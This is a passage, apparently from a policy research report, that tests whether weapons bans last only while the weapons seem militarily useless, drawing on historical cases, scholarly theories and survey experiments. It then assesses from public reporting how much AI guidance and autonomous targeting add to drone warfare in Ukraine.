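| Cluster munitions, 2008; since 2022 | Useful | High in Lithuania | Partial | Russia never joined | Yes | In force; one left; no known use by a party |
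| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low among senior American officials | No known test | Dazzlers | Yes | Fairly | In force; stayed; armies kept it |

### Where the utility claim fits

Perceived usefulness has almost nothing to explain on the first measure of durability, because only one text in the table has lapsed, the balloon ban of 1899, and it had an expiry clause. It explains more on the second measure. States left or declined to renew three of the rules, on balloons, mines and cluster munitions, and in each case some of those states had come to expect more from the weapon.

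For eleven of the thirteen rules in the table, at least one state expected a large gain from the weapon, either from the start or soon afterwards. In ten of those eleven cases, a state that expected such a gain broke the rule, withdrew from it or refused to renew it. The other two rules, on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, cover weapons that most armies valued little, and they have mostly held.

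This count makes the claim look better supported than it is. A row counts as a failure if a single tempted government abandons the rule, even if some 160 others stay, as with mines. The four rows on gas share a history, so they aren't four independent tests. Historians also find breaches more easily than cases where a general resisted temptation and left no record.

The eleventh case, gas in Europe between 1939 and 1945, is a sound exception and so refutes the claim that a rule lasts *only* while the weapon seems of little use. American restraint with gas in the Pacific in 1945 is a second, less clear-cut exception. Scharre and Lamberth come to a similar view from a longer list of cases. They find that most successful bans concern weapons that are not very effective, but they think it oversimplified to conclude that no useful weapon can be banned. The cases in the table are still consistent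 with a looser claim, that armies are more likely to break a rule the more they expect to gain by it.

### Is the low value read back from the ban's success?

A weapon is easy to call useless after armies have left it alone, so perceived usefulness should be judged only from beliefs recorded before the outcome was known. Several rows pass this test. Ardagh's defence of the dum-dum, the American air school's lessons of 1926 and Dill's gas proposal of June 1940 all date from before anyone could know whether the rule would hold.

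The evidence in the laser row is weaker, because some of it comes from officials defending a decision already taken to give up the weapon, and they had a reason to understate its value. The mine row has the reverse problem. The five governments explained the mine's value in the same notices that announced their exit from the ban, so they had a reason to overstate it.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply with most treaties partly because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. By that standard, the laser protocol looks shallow, and so does the expanding-bullet ban for every army except Britain's.

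An agreement's depth can change after it is signed, though. The 1925 Protocol required Germany to give up little when it had no nerve agents. By 1944 Germany had tabun in quantity, and the same rule required it to give up much more. Early rules differ from other shallow agreements because nobody can tell at the signing how deep they will turn out to be.

### Did the bans make the weapons less useful?

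A ban may also *cause* the low value that seems to explain its success, as Price argued about gas.

The strength of the effect should depend on what the rule forbids. The 1925 Protocol did not ban research or production, so it can hardly have made gas less effective, though it may have made staff officers plan for it less seriously. Bans on possession should have more effect. Syria's disarmament, for example, left its government relying mainly on a much weaker gas.

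Finland is the most useful test of this mechanism. It had destroyed its stockpile, so it had to consider the cost of making new mines before leaving the treaty. It still left within thirteen years of joining, so a change in the threat outweighed that cost.

A ban can also affect how useful a weapon is, which the literature on taboos tends to overlook. If armies trust a ban, they may spend less on masks, vaccines or eye protection, and a surprise attack then does more harm. A well-kept ban can therefore make the weapon more valuable to anyone who breaks it. There is too little evidence about what Soviet generals wanted from their biological programme to say whether it was an example.

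Reverse causation is therefore a serious problem for the laser case and a smaller one for gas. It cannot explain the rules that failed, because the expected military value of those weapons rose despite the rules.

### Separating usefulness from retaliation

Eric Posner, a law professor, writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a note on a book about compliance, that governments obey the law of war when the enemy's retaliation would hurt them more than a temporary advantage could help them. They may break it if they would come out ahead even if the enemy broke it too, or if the rule hurts the enemy so much that nobody can expect the enemy to comply.

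Suppose a state gains *g* from using a weapon and loses *c* if the enemy uses it, and the chance that the enemy replies in kind is *p*. If the enemy would otherwise hold back, breaking the rule is worth *g* − *pc*, so the state does better to keep the rule when *g* < *pc*. If the gain is 5 and the loss is 20, the state keeps the rule when the chance of a reply is above one in four and breaks it when the chance is lower, even though the weapon is equally useful in both cases.

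A rule's clarity matters because accidents can be mistaken for breaches. Under a vague rule there is some chance, *e*, that the enemy makes this mistake and attacks even though the state complied. Compliance then carries an expected loss of *ec*, and the state is better off keeping the rule only if *g* < (*p* − *e*)*c*. If the enemy is certain to answer a breach and *e* is one in five, the largest gain a state will forgo falls from 20 to 16. The chance of such a mistake was very small for "no gas" but large for "military targets only", because crews could not find the right town at night.

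Neither term covers stigma. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot explain the non-use of either chemical or nuclear weapons, and that ideas of right conduct must be part of the explanation. The United States had a far larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 but did not use it. In the algebra, stigma is an extra penalty, *s*, that a state suffers for a breach whether or not anyone retaliates. Explaining Britain's restraint with expanding bullets on the Indian frontier requires such a term, since fear of retaliation in kind can hardly account for it.

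Thirteen rows are too few to separate these factors by counting alone, because four yes-or-no factors (value, substitute, reply in kind, clarity) can combine in sixteen ways. The factors also tend to occur together. The two rules on weapons of low expected value also drew a fairly clear line and left armies a good substitute, so any of these three factors could explain their success equally well. The two vaguest rules, on gas shells and the bombing of towns, both concerned weapons that somebody hoped would be very useful.

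Pairs of cases that differ in one respect are more informative. Japan and Iraq each used gas on a weaker enemy but not on a stronger one, which is good evidence that fear of retaliation restrained them. The submarine rule was about as clear as a rule can be, yet the main users of submarines broke it, so clarity is not enough to make a rule last. No pair isolates the effect of clarity well. In 1940 Britain and Germany kept to the clear rule on gas and abandoned the vague one on bombing, but they also expected bombing to be more useful militarily.

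### The habits of armed forces

The table defines usefulness by what "Britain" or "Germany" expected, but Jeffrey Legro argues that states do not hold such beliefs as units. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), he asks why Britain and Germany observed some limits in the Second World War and broke others. He attributes the difference to the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled view of the right way to fight. A service pushes for weapons that suit this view and neglects the rest. In war it supplies the plans, the trained crews and most of the advice, so by the time ministers have to decide, some options are ready and others hardly exist.

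Legro's three cases are submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and gas. The German navy's submarine arm had built itself around attacking trade, and the limits at sea were the first to fail. The Royal Air Force regarded strategic bombing as its reason for existing, while much of the Luftwaffe trained to support the army, and Britain was the first to widen the air war between the two countries, in May 1940. Neither the British nor the German army much liked gas. Legro returned to the question in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), where he scored the three prohibitions on how specific, how long-standing and how widely accepted they were. The services' habits predicted restraint better than the strength of the rule did, and the submarine rule was among the stronger ones.

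The Japanese navy also fits his account. Its submariners had trained to sink warships and mostly kept hunting them, although the American supply lines across the Pacific were long and exposed. The navy could have gained a good deal by attacking trade but did not see this.

The American navy is harder for his theory to explain. Its plans for submarines were much like Japan's, yet it began attacking merchant ships at once. Senior officers had prepared for this, so one could argue that the navy's culture had already begun to change, but then it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the theory. Churchill's interest in gas in 1940 and 1944 is a different problem, because a political leader pressed for a weapon that much of the military disliked.

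Michael Desch reviewed this family of theories in *Culture Clash* and concluded that culture is at best a useful supplement to explanations from power and interest. That seems fair for Legro's theory, which is also less of a rival to the utility claim than Legro suggests. A service expects more from a weapon it prizes than from one it dislikes. Legro adds an account of where perceived utility comes from, and a reason to expect it to be wrong in predictable ways and slow to change.

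### Failed rules as material for later ones

In *A Matter of Time* (2025), a study of the explosive bullet, bombing from the air and the blinding laser, Sarah Percy and Neil Renic accept that a ban has the best chance when a weapon seems to offer little military value and its moral problems seem severe. But they object to treating an early rule as finished after its first failure. They argue that a rule should be judged both as a response to the weapon it was written to address and as a basis for later law.

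The second judgement rests on how diplomats work. People who want to ban an untried weapon have no victims to point to, and governments can put the matter off. Campaigners respond by comparing the weapon to something already banned, as the ICRC did when it compared lasers to the gas of 1918. Each existing rule gives them another possible comparison. In 1898, a year before the Hague conference, members of the British parliament were already asking whether the dum-dum bullet violated the ban on explosive bullets. The government could answer that its bullet did not explode, but it had more trouble with the charge that it was ignoring the spirit of the earlier ban.

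Bombing is their hardest case. They accept that the rules did not protect the cities, but point out that governments felt obliged to make excuses for bombing. France justified its airmen's first large raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that the factories made poison gas. In the 1930s the League of Nations drew on the unratified rules of 1923 to condemn the bombing of towns in Spain and China. On this view, the drafters of 1977 were completing work that others had begun in 1899.

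It is hard to see what could refute this argument, because if a rule that holds is a success and a rule that fails is material for a later success, every early rule will eventually seem worthwhile. Percy and Renic acknowledge that progress is not guaranteed and that nuclear arms control has been going backward. But to support their argument, they would have to compare what happened with a world in which nobody had tried to regulate bombing before 1914, which they cannot do. States might have written much the same protocol in 1977 anyway, after two world wars and with laser-guided bombs in service. Early wording can also do harm, as the terms "undefended" towns and gas "projectiles" did when they gave governments a ready excuse.

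Their claim that the ban on explosive bullets has gone mostly unchallenged is also overstated, because armies have fired such bullets at aircraft and vehicles.

Percy and Renic argue more persuasively that a weapon's high expected value can win support for a ban from states that fear it will be used against them. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of the British army, wanted the army to look into dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 Britain had changed its mind, which Percy and Renic attribute to worry about its naval supremacy. They add that this worry was mistaken, since aircraft turned out to help navies as well as threaten them, and that such mistakes are an opportunity for anyone trying to get a rule adopted.

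This corrects Royse on how rules come to be adopted but does less to explain how they last. Fear brought Britain into the 1907 declaration but did not bring in any of the four leading air powers, so the rule bound mainly states with little ability to bomb from the air. The laser protocol suggests that fear works better when a country able to build the weapon also has much to lose from it.

### Rules that outlast violations

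Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, examine four norms that other scholars had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one in favour of formally declaring war. They argue that none has vanished. A norm may become obsolete when the activity it governs disappears, a newer norm may replace it, or states may modify it, but it seldom simply ceases to exist, because many related norms support it. They regard compliance as a poor measure of a norm's strength, since compliance rises and falls and a norm can recover after years of violations.

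The table supports them in that the rules' texts have survived and most parties have stayed. Submarine crews ignored the 1936 rule for most of the Second World War, but no state renounced it afterwards. The mine treaty remains in force after five states left, and Ukraine announced a suspension instead of quietly ignoring the treaty.

But a rule matters to a merchant seaman because a submarine commander may obey it. If compliance does not count, the finding that norms rarely die is nearly true by definition. Rules do last on paper, and that may be worth having for the reasons Percy and Renic give, but it is not the same as restraint. The two accounts conflict with the utility claim less than they appear to, because they mostly concern the first two measures and the utility claim mostly concerns the third.

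Panke and Petersohn dispute the finding itself. They argue that a norm disappears only when its challengers are stronger than its defenders, the surrounding conditions are changing, and the norm is precise. Precision matters because states abandon a norm they cannot reinterpret to fit new conditions, whereas they can stretch a vague one. The precision that makes breaches of a weapons rule easy to recognize would therefore also make the rule more likely to disappear.

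The weapons cases only partly support this. The balloon ban was precise, but it did not last once conditions changed and the strongest air powers wanted to be rid of it. The 1868 bullet rule, with its 400-gram limit, was at least as precise. Armies still reinterpreted it as a rule about firing at people, not at aircraft, and nobody amended the text.

### Compliance across a century of wars

James Morrow has compiled the largest data set on whether armies follow the laws of war. It covers 48 wars and scores each side's conduct towards each enemy on each issue, from the treatment of prisoners to the use of gas. According to *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, limits on attacking civilians have generally failed, and the rules on prisoners worked in some wars but not in others.

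Morrow's explanation comes from game theory. A rule between states at war has to be self-enforcing, which it is if each side does best by complying as long as the other complies, and if each expects the other to see it that way. He calls the second condition a common conjecture, and he thinks treaties mainly serve to create it by putting the shared expectation in writing. The law can then fail in two ways. A state may openly reject the rule, or it may accept the rule and still benefit from breaking it.

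The statistical results appeared in Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*:

- If both sides have ratified the treaty, each responds more strongly to what the other does.
- Democracies that ratify are more likely to comply. For other governments, ratification makes no difference to conduct.
- Compliance is lowest on the issues where individual soldiers have most scope to break the rules on their own.

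The third result offers an explanation for the record on gas that does not depend on gas's military value. A frightened private can shoot a prisoner, but starting a gas war takes factories, special shells and an order from the top. A government that wants to keep the rule can therefore make its army keep it. This helps to explain why armies observed the gas rule better than the one on prisoners. It does not explain why they also observed it so much better than the rule on bombing cities, since air staffs controlled bombers centrally too, although that control failed when crews got lost.

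Morrow's later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war. This counts against the version of the utility claim in which armies break rules because fighting teaches them what a weapon can do, since breaches should then become more common as a war goes on. The pattern seems to fit better with governments that went to war already intending to break the rule, or that saw the most to gain from striking first. The early rules are partly an exception, perhaps because there was more to learn. Chlorine came almost nine months into the First World War, and the bombing of London and Berlin almost a year into the Second.

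Morrow's data cover treaties and conduct, not what armies expected to gain, so they cannot be used to test the utility claim directly. His ratification result may also reflect which states choose to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), by the political scientist Jana von Stein, raises this objection about treaties generally, arguing that the states that join may be the ones that already meant to behave well. Morrow would partly agree, since he reads a democracy's ratification as a signal of its intentions. New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War* says that, on his account, treaties both signal intentions and make clear what each side expects.

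The best statistical support for the utility claim comes from a study of the killing of civilians. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), looked at all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Governments that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions did not deliberately kill fewer civilians than others, even if they were democracies and even if both sides had signed. The military situation was a much better predictor. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, long wars and fights against guerrillas, where commanders are most likely to think that killing civilians will help. They inferred what commanders expected from the type of war, without observing it directly. The study also concerns a rule about targets rather than weapons, and Morrow finds that the rules on civilians are among those states keep least.

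### Survey experiments

Unlike a historical comparison, an experiment can change a weapon's effectiveness while keeping everything else the same. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino did this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) with a representative sample of American adults. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a remote site in Syria, and the United States could attack the site with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the participant's group.

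When a nuclear and a non-nuclear strike were equally likely to work, about a fifth of participants in a survey experiment preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. That increase of some 30 percentage points is large for a survey experiment, and it came from the weapon's relative effectiveness alone. Those who still opposed the nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to reciprocity than to a taboo.

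In Sagan and Valentino's follow-up, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), close to 60 percent of respondents approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, when the alternative was a ground war expected to kill 20,000 Americans. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery ran a version of that experiment for *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that most Americans still thought it wrong to target civilians. Prompting people to think about the laws of war reduced support for the attack, so a rule can move opinion against a useful weapon, at least when people are reminded of it.

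Studies of autonomous weapons have had similar results. In earlier polls, Americans had opposed such weapons when asked about them in the abstract. Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reported two experiments in which American participants became significantly more supportive of developing them after reading that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more supportive of using them if this would protect American troops. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, tested the strength of the aversion on a large American sample. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed that an autonomous system would make more or fewer errors than one with a human operator. The study found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove the opposition.

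These experiments show that ordinary people care about a weapon's effectiveness, and that many of them drop their aversion to it when the advantage is big enough. They show less about armies, because a survey participant risks nothing, knows the exact odds of success and faces no enemy who can hit back. An air staff in 1939 had to estimate all the odds, and its estimates were poor.

The evidence is mixed on how far the survey results carry over to the people who decide. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments tested on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists usually assume. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) gives more reason to doubt that the surveys carry over. Pauly examined records of American war games from the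 Cold War, in which officials and officers played out crises over several days. The players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when the weapons offered a military advantage. Although it was only a game, they had to argue the decision out with colleagues and respond to the other side's next move.

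## How much does AI add to drones and other weapons in combat?

Drones carry out most of the strikes in the war in Ukraine, but people still seem to fly most of the small ones from launch to impact. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at more than 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska 2026) reports that Ukraine set aside about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026.

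These numbers measure the value of drones in general. The military value of AI is how much more useful a drone is with it than when a pilot flies the same drone without it. A ban on autonomous weapon systems would take away only part of that added value, because some uses of AI leave the choice of target to a person.

### Terminal guidance

Armies want AI in drones mainly because of jamming. *The shifting battlefield* (Stewart, 2025) reports that jamming has in some battles increased the error of precision weapons from under 20 metres to more than a kilometre. Small attack drones are even more vulnerable to jamming, because a pilot steers them by radio while watching video from their cameras. The last few hundred metres are the hardest, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and a portable jammer can protect everything within 200 to 300 metres.

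Terminal guidance takes over for that last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by a Washington think tank, describes two Ukrainian systems that work roughly like this:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by radio and looks for a target on the video.
2. The pilot selects the target, for example a truck, and flips a switch. A red square appears around it.
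3. A small computer on the drone now tracks the truck from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. One algorithm follows the target while another handles the flying.
4. The drone enters the jammed zone and the pilot loses the picture. The software carries on, because it needs only the drone's own camera.
5. The drone hits or misses. If the radio link has survived, the pilot can still make small corrections, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank.

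Missiles could navigate by images before modern AI. In the 1980s, American Tomahawks were already comparing the ground below them with stored images. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does the same with a control unit that weighs about 20 kilograms, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons. A computer the size of a credit card can now do this, and Kryzhanivska puts its price at about $100. That makes the technique cheap enough for weapons that armies use by the thousand.

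### Where the software chooses the target

With terminal guidance, a person picks the target and decides to attack it before the software takes over, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system. It may be impossible to call the drone back after that, but the same is true of an artillery shell.

An autonomous weapon also has to find its own target, which requires software that can tell a tank from a tractor. Ukrainian companies already sell such software. CSIS describes a kit from ZIR System that recognizes infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. CSIS found that in early 2025 an operator still approved each attack. AIN argues that removing this approval requires no new hardware or software.

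A few weapons have worked without such approval for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives at enemy radars when it detects their signals. A United Nations panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020 and could strike without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone that way.

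The war in Ukraine now provides more evidence, though much of it comes from one side. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a study for the Institute for the Study of War, cites a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert on a new Russian drone. The drone reportedly detected, classified and selected targets, and needed no operator to authorize the strike. Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six.

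On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It crashed into a wall and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators set only the general area and that AI on board did the targeting. Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026), which summarizes a *New York Times* investigation, lists their evidence:

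- the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator;
- none of the roughly six drones in the group sent radio signals back;
- drones of this type contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it struck. It is weaker evidence that the software chose the target, because a drone with a stored picture of the petrol station would not need an antenna either. Dubow (2026) says in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the attack may be the first in which a Russian drone relied entirely on its own AI. If the expert Stepanenko cites was right, Russia had been testing such drones for more than a year.

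After drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin argued that Russia was using daytime attacks to calibrate its terminal guidance. According to Kryzhanivska's summary, he said Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city within 48 hours and used civilians' videos to see what they had hit. If he is right, Russia expects a lot from the technology but does not yet consider it finished. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), published that September, also concluded that AI could not yet fully replace an operator.

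### Hit rates with and without AI

The most quoted figure comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Several Ukrainian military organizations and companies confirmed these numbers in interviews, but CSIS gives no count of missions and does not compare drones with and without autonomous navigation on the same targets in the same conditions. The companies were selling the systems, and the soldiers may have remembered their successful missions better than their failed ones.

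The CSIS figures are also not quite consistent. CSIS reports that the success rate rises from 15 to 75 percent, which is a factor of five. But it also says that a strike becomes three to four times as likely to succeed, which would raise the rate to only 45 to 60 percent.

| What the figure describes | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Success of most small, cheap drones | 10–15% | Soldiers, interviewed by CSIS |
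| Success of highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Soldiers, interviewed by CSIS |
| Success with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Soldiers and makers, interviewed by CSIS |
| Range at which software recognizes targets | 1 km on average, 2 km at best | Mostly makers, interviewed by CSIS |
| The same range for small drones' cameras | Less than 500 m | Another maker, quoted by Stepanenko |
| Fastest target one system can hit | 80 km/h | Makers, interviewed by CSIS |
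| Price of one guidance module | $50–100 | Its maker, interviewed by CSIS |
| AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 | 10,000, against nearly 2 million drones built | Outside study (CSIS) |

Other estimates of what drones achieve without AI are higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so up to 40 percent reached them. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew such drones, reported that 43 percent of his unit's missions succeeded. If drones without AI already succeed 43 percent of the time, a 75 percent success rate with AI is 1.7 times as high, a useful gain but much smaller than the lower estimates imply.

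Terminal guidance is also limited because it helps only drones that get close enough to lock on. If half of all drones get that far and 30 percent of those hit, the overall hit rate is 15 percent. Software that tripled the hit rate after lock-on to 90 percent would raise the overall rate to 45 percent. To reach 75 percent overall, at least three drones in four would have to get within lock-on range. That is hard where the enemy jams the whole front line and not just the area around each target. One Ukrainian system has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out of the jamming.

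Software also makes mistakes that a pilot might not. Stepanenko describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Fog, rain, snow and darkness make the cameras less effective. CSIS says both that AI can identify targets despite decoys and camouflage and that these can confuse it. How well it copes probably depends on how recently engineers retrained the software on the enemy's latest tricks.

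Sources disagree about whether AI drones can hit moving targets. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years called it "raw" and said that drones had trouble homing in on anything that moved. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. But the makers who spoke to CSIS said their drones could hit moving targets.

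Even a hit may not destroy the target. CSIS found that drones with AI guidance usually struck within a "reasonable radius", close enough to damage a tank but not precise enough to hit its weakest point.

The figures published in 2026 don't show how much AI adds, because they measure other things. In Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026), the commander of Ukraine's National Guard writes that his drone crews hit targets twice as often in 2026 and destroyed them more than four times as often. He seems to mean hits over a given period, which also rise when a force has more drones and crews. The National Guard had also been switching to a different way of countering jamming.

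### What a hit costs

A guidance module can be worth buying even if its makers exaggerate. The example below uses invented prices, but its hit rates are in the range claimed above.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, average pilot | $500 | 15% | $3,333 |
| With module, as good as its makers say | $700 | 75% | $933 |
| With module, disappointing | $700 | 30% | $2,333 |
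| No module, very skilled pilot | $500 | 50% | $1,000 |

The cost per hit is the drone's price divided by its hit rate. A $200 module makes the drone 1.4 times as expensive, so it pays for itself once the hit rate rises by more than a factor of 1.4, from 15 to 21 percent for the average pilot. A $100 module pays for itself above a factor of 1.2. So even a fairly poor module can lower the average pilot's cost per hit.

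A very skilled crew gains much less. Its hit rate would need to rise from 50 to 70 percent to break even, and at 75 percent it would save only $67 per hit. The module's main benefit may be letting ordinary soldiers do what only a few experts could do before. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

CSIS says a crew with guided drones often needs one or two per target instead of eight or nine. The time saved can matter more than the money, because during each extra launch the target may drive off or the enemy may find the crew. However, fitting one company's kit to a new model of drone took from several weeks to a month.

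### Fibre-optic drones

A drone can also defeat jamming by trailing a hair-thin glass fibre, which unwinds from a spool as it flies and carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. There is no radio signal to jam, and hills do not block the picture. Wire-guided missiles work on the same principle, and armies have used them for decades.

Russia began using fibre-optic drones in large numbers in mid-2024. According to Stepanenko, both armies had run into trouble with machine vision and turned to fibre because it was simple and already worked. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. So it would be wrong to credit AI with the National Guard's better results without knowing how much fibre contributed.

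Russia uses both methods on the same aircraft, the Molniya. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that in November Russian forces made more use of a version that a pilot flies by cable.

Fibre is a good substitute for terminal guidance near the front. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact, can tell a decoy from a tank as well as anyone can on a screen, and can break off the attack. To use invented numbers again, if the cable added $400 to the $500 drone and raised its hit rate to 50 percent, each hit would cost $1,800. That is about twice the cost per hit with a module that works as its makers say, but less than with one that performs poorly.

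The cable also has drawbacks. The spool leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, the fibre can snag or break, and each drone needs a pilot for the whole flight. The cable's length also limits the range to some tens of kilometres, so a drone that depends on it cannot reach a city or an airfield far behind the front.

Fibre is one alternative, and better satellite navigation may be another. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) cites researchers who credit the improved navigation.

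### Interceptors, swarms and ground robots

An interceptor drone has little time to correct its course before hitting another drone in the air, so terminal guidance ought to help it more than it helps a drone attacking a parked truck. The published results don't show whether it does. Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, gives a single kill rate for Ukraine's defence against jet-powered drones and does not separate interceptors with AI from those without it.

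The best evidence that AI could make drones more useful in combat comes from failures of the communications link. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes how problems with the satellite internet service Starlink threatened Ukraine's progress. In November, new speed restrictions on Starshield, its military version, disrupted the crews hunting Russian drones. Kryzhanivska cites a report that after three days all missions relying on the service had failed. An interceptor that could finish the chase on its own would be less vulnerable to such disruptions, but it would still need guidance to the right part of the sky.

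Drones flying in a group are a swarm only if they share information and divide the targets among themselves. CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in early 2025, and the Russian groups that observers have described since then had about six drones each. There is no good evidence yet that swarms hit more targets than the same number of separate drones.

Ground robots are further behind, because mud, ditches and rubble are harder to cross than air. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested AI navigation for a ground robot in combat. They presented it as the first mission of its kind in the world. One successful test shows that the method can work, but is not enough to estimate how reliable it is.

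### Is the advantage large, and will it last?

Some people close to the war think AI will transform it. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, sees in Ukraine one of the largest military revolutions in history. Schmidt's company makes AI drones, so he stands to gain from saying this. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has less to gain, and he warned that by 2027 autonomous weapons would turn the battlefield into something "totally ruthless".

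Their view has better support than their forecasts. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and software that lets one person control several drones, or lets a beginner hit targets as well as an expert, eases the shortage. AI may also allow long-range attacks that are otherwise impossible. AIN points out that without satellite links or a chain of relays, a long-range drone can attack only targets whose position its operators already know. A drone that recognizes targets by itself could search an area for moving trains or air-defence vehicles. AIN adds that even a 25 percent error rate would not deter Russia, because the drones are cheap and numerous. That judgement is only about military value, since the errors would include attacks on civilians.

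The argument that AI adds only modestly is based mainly on what armies have bought. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equaled about 0.5% of the drones it built that year. One Ukrainian company has since reportedly delivered more than 50,000 lock-on modules, but 50,000 would equip less than 1% of the 9 million drones in the 2026 budget. The true share is higher because other companies also sell modules, but there seems to be no public count. Stepanenko judged in June 2025 that neither army had used AI drones at scale and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. The strikes on Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv show that Russia has made progress since then, but they don't show that its drones now hit more often.

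Any lead may also be short. Each side can copy the other's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, although encryption protects the software for longer. The Nvidia computers in Russian drones are not officially on sale in Russia, but buyers can get them from resellers, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Ukraine's large collection of combat video gave it an advantage in training software. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has now opened its own combat data to drone developers.

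On this evidence, AI has so far been useful but not decisive near the front, where fibre-optic cable provides many of the same benefits. It could add much more at long range, where cable isn't an option, but the evidence for that comes from only a handful of strikes. Armies' expectations of AI seem to be rising faster than the evidence that it works, as happened with bombing in the 1920s.

Armies would find AI hard to give up even if the lead it gave them was short-lived. Once both sides have terminal guidance, neither may gain much over the other, but an army that gave it up alone would go back to losing drones to jamming while its enemy did not. It would lose less by giving up only the software that chooses targets, since its pilots could still mark targets and let the drones finish the attack. But pilots can do this only if they can see the target at some point in the flight, which is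 often impossible a few hundred kilometres behind the front.

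## How much does AI add to choosing targets and planning operations?

Before an attack, someone has to find a target, decide whether it is worth attacking and choose a weapon. AI decision-support systems suggest targets, plans or priorities to the people who make these decisions. Their value is harder to measure than that of AI on a drone, which can be judged by whether the drone hits its target. Software can produce a long list of targets in minutes, but the length of the list doesn't show whether the targets are correct or whether destroying them would help win the war.

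### From sensor data to a strike order

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. American drones had been recording more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a process that runs roughly like this:

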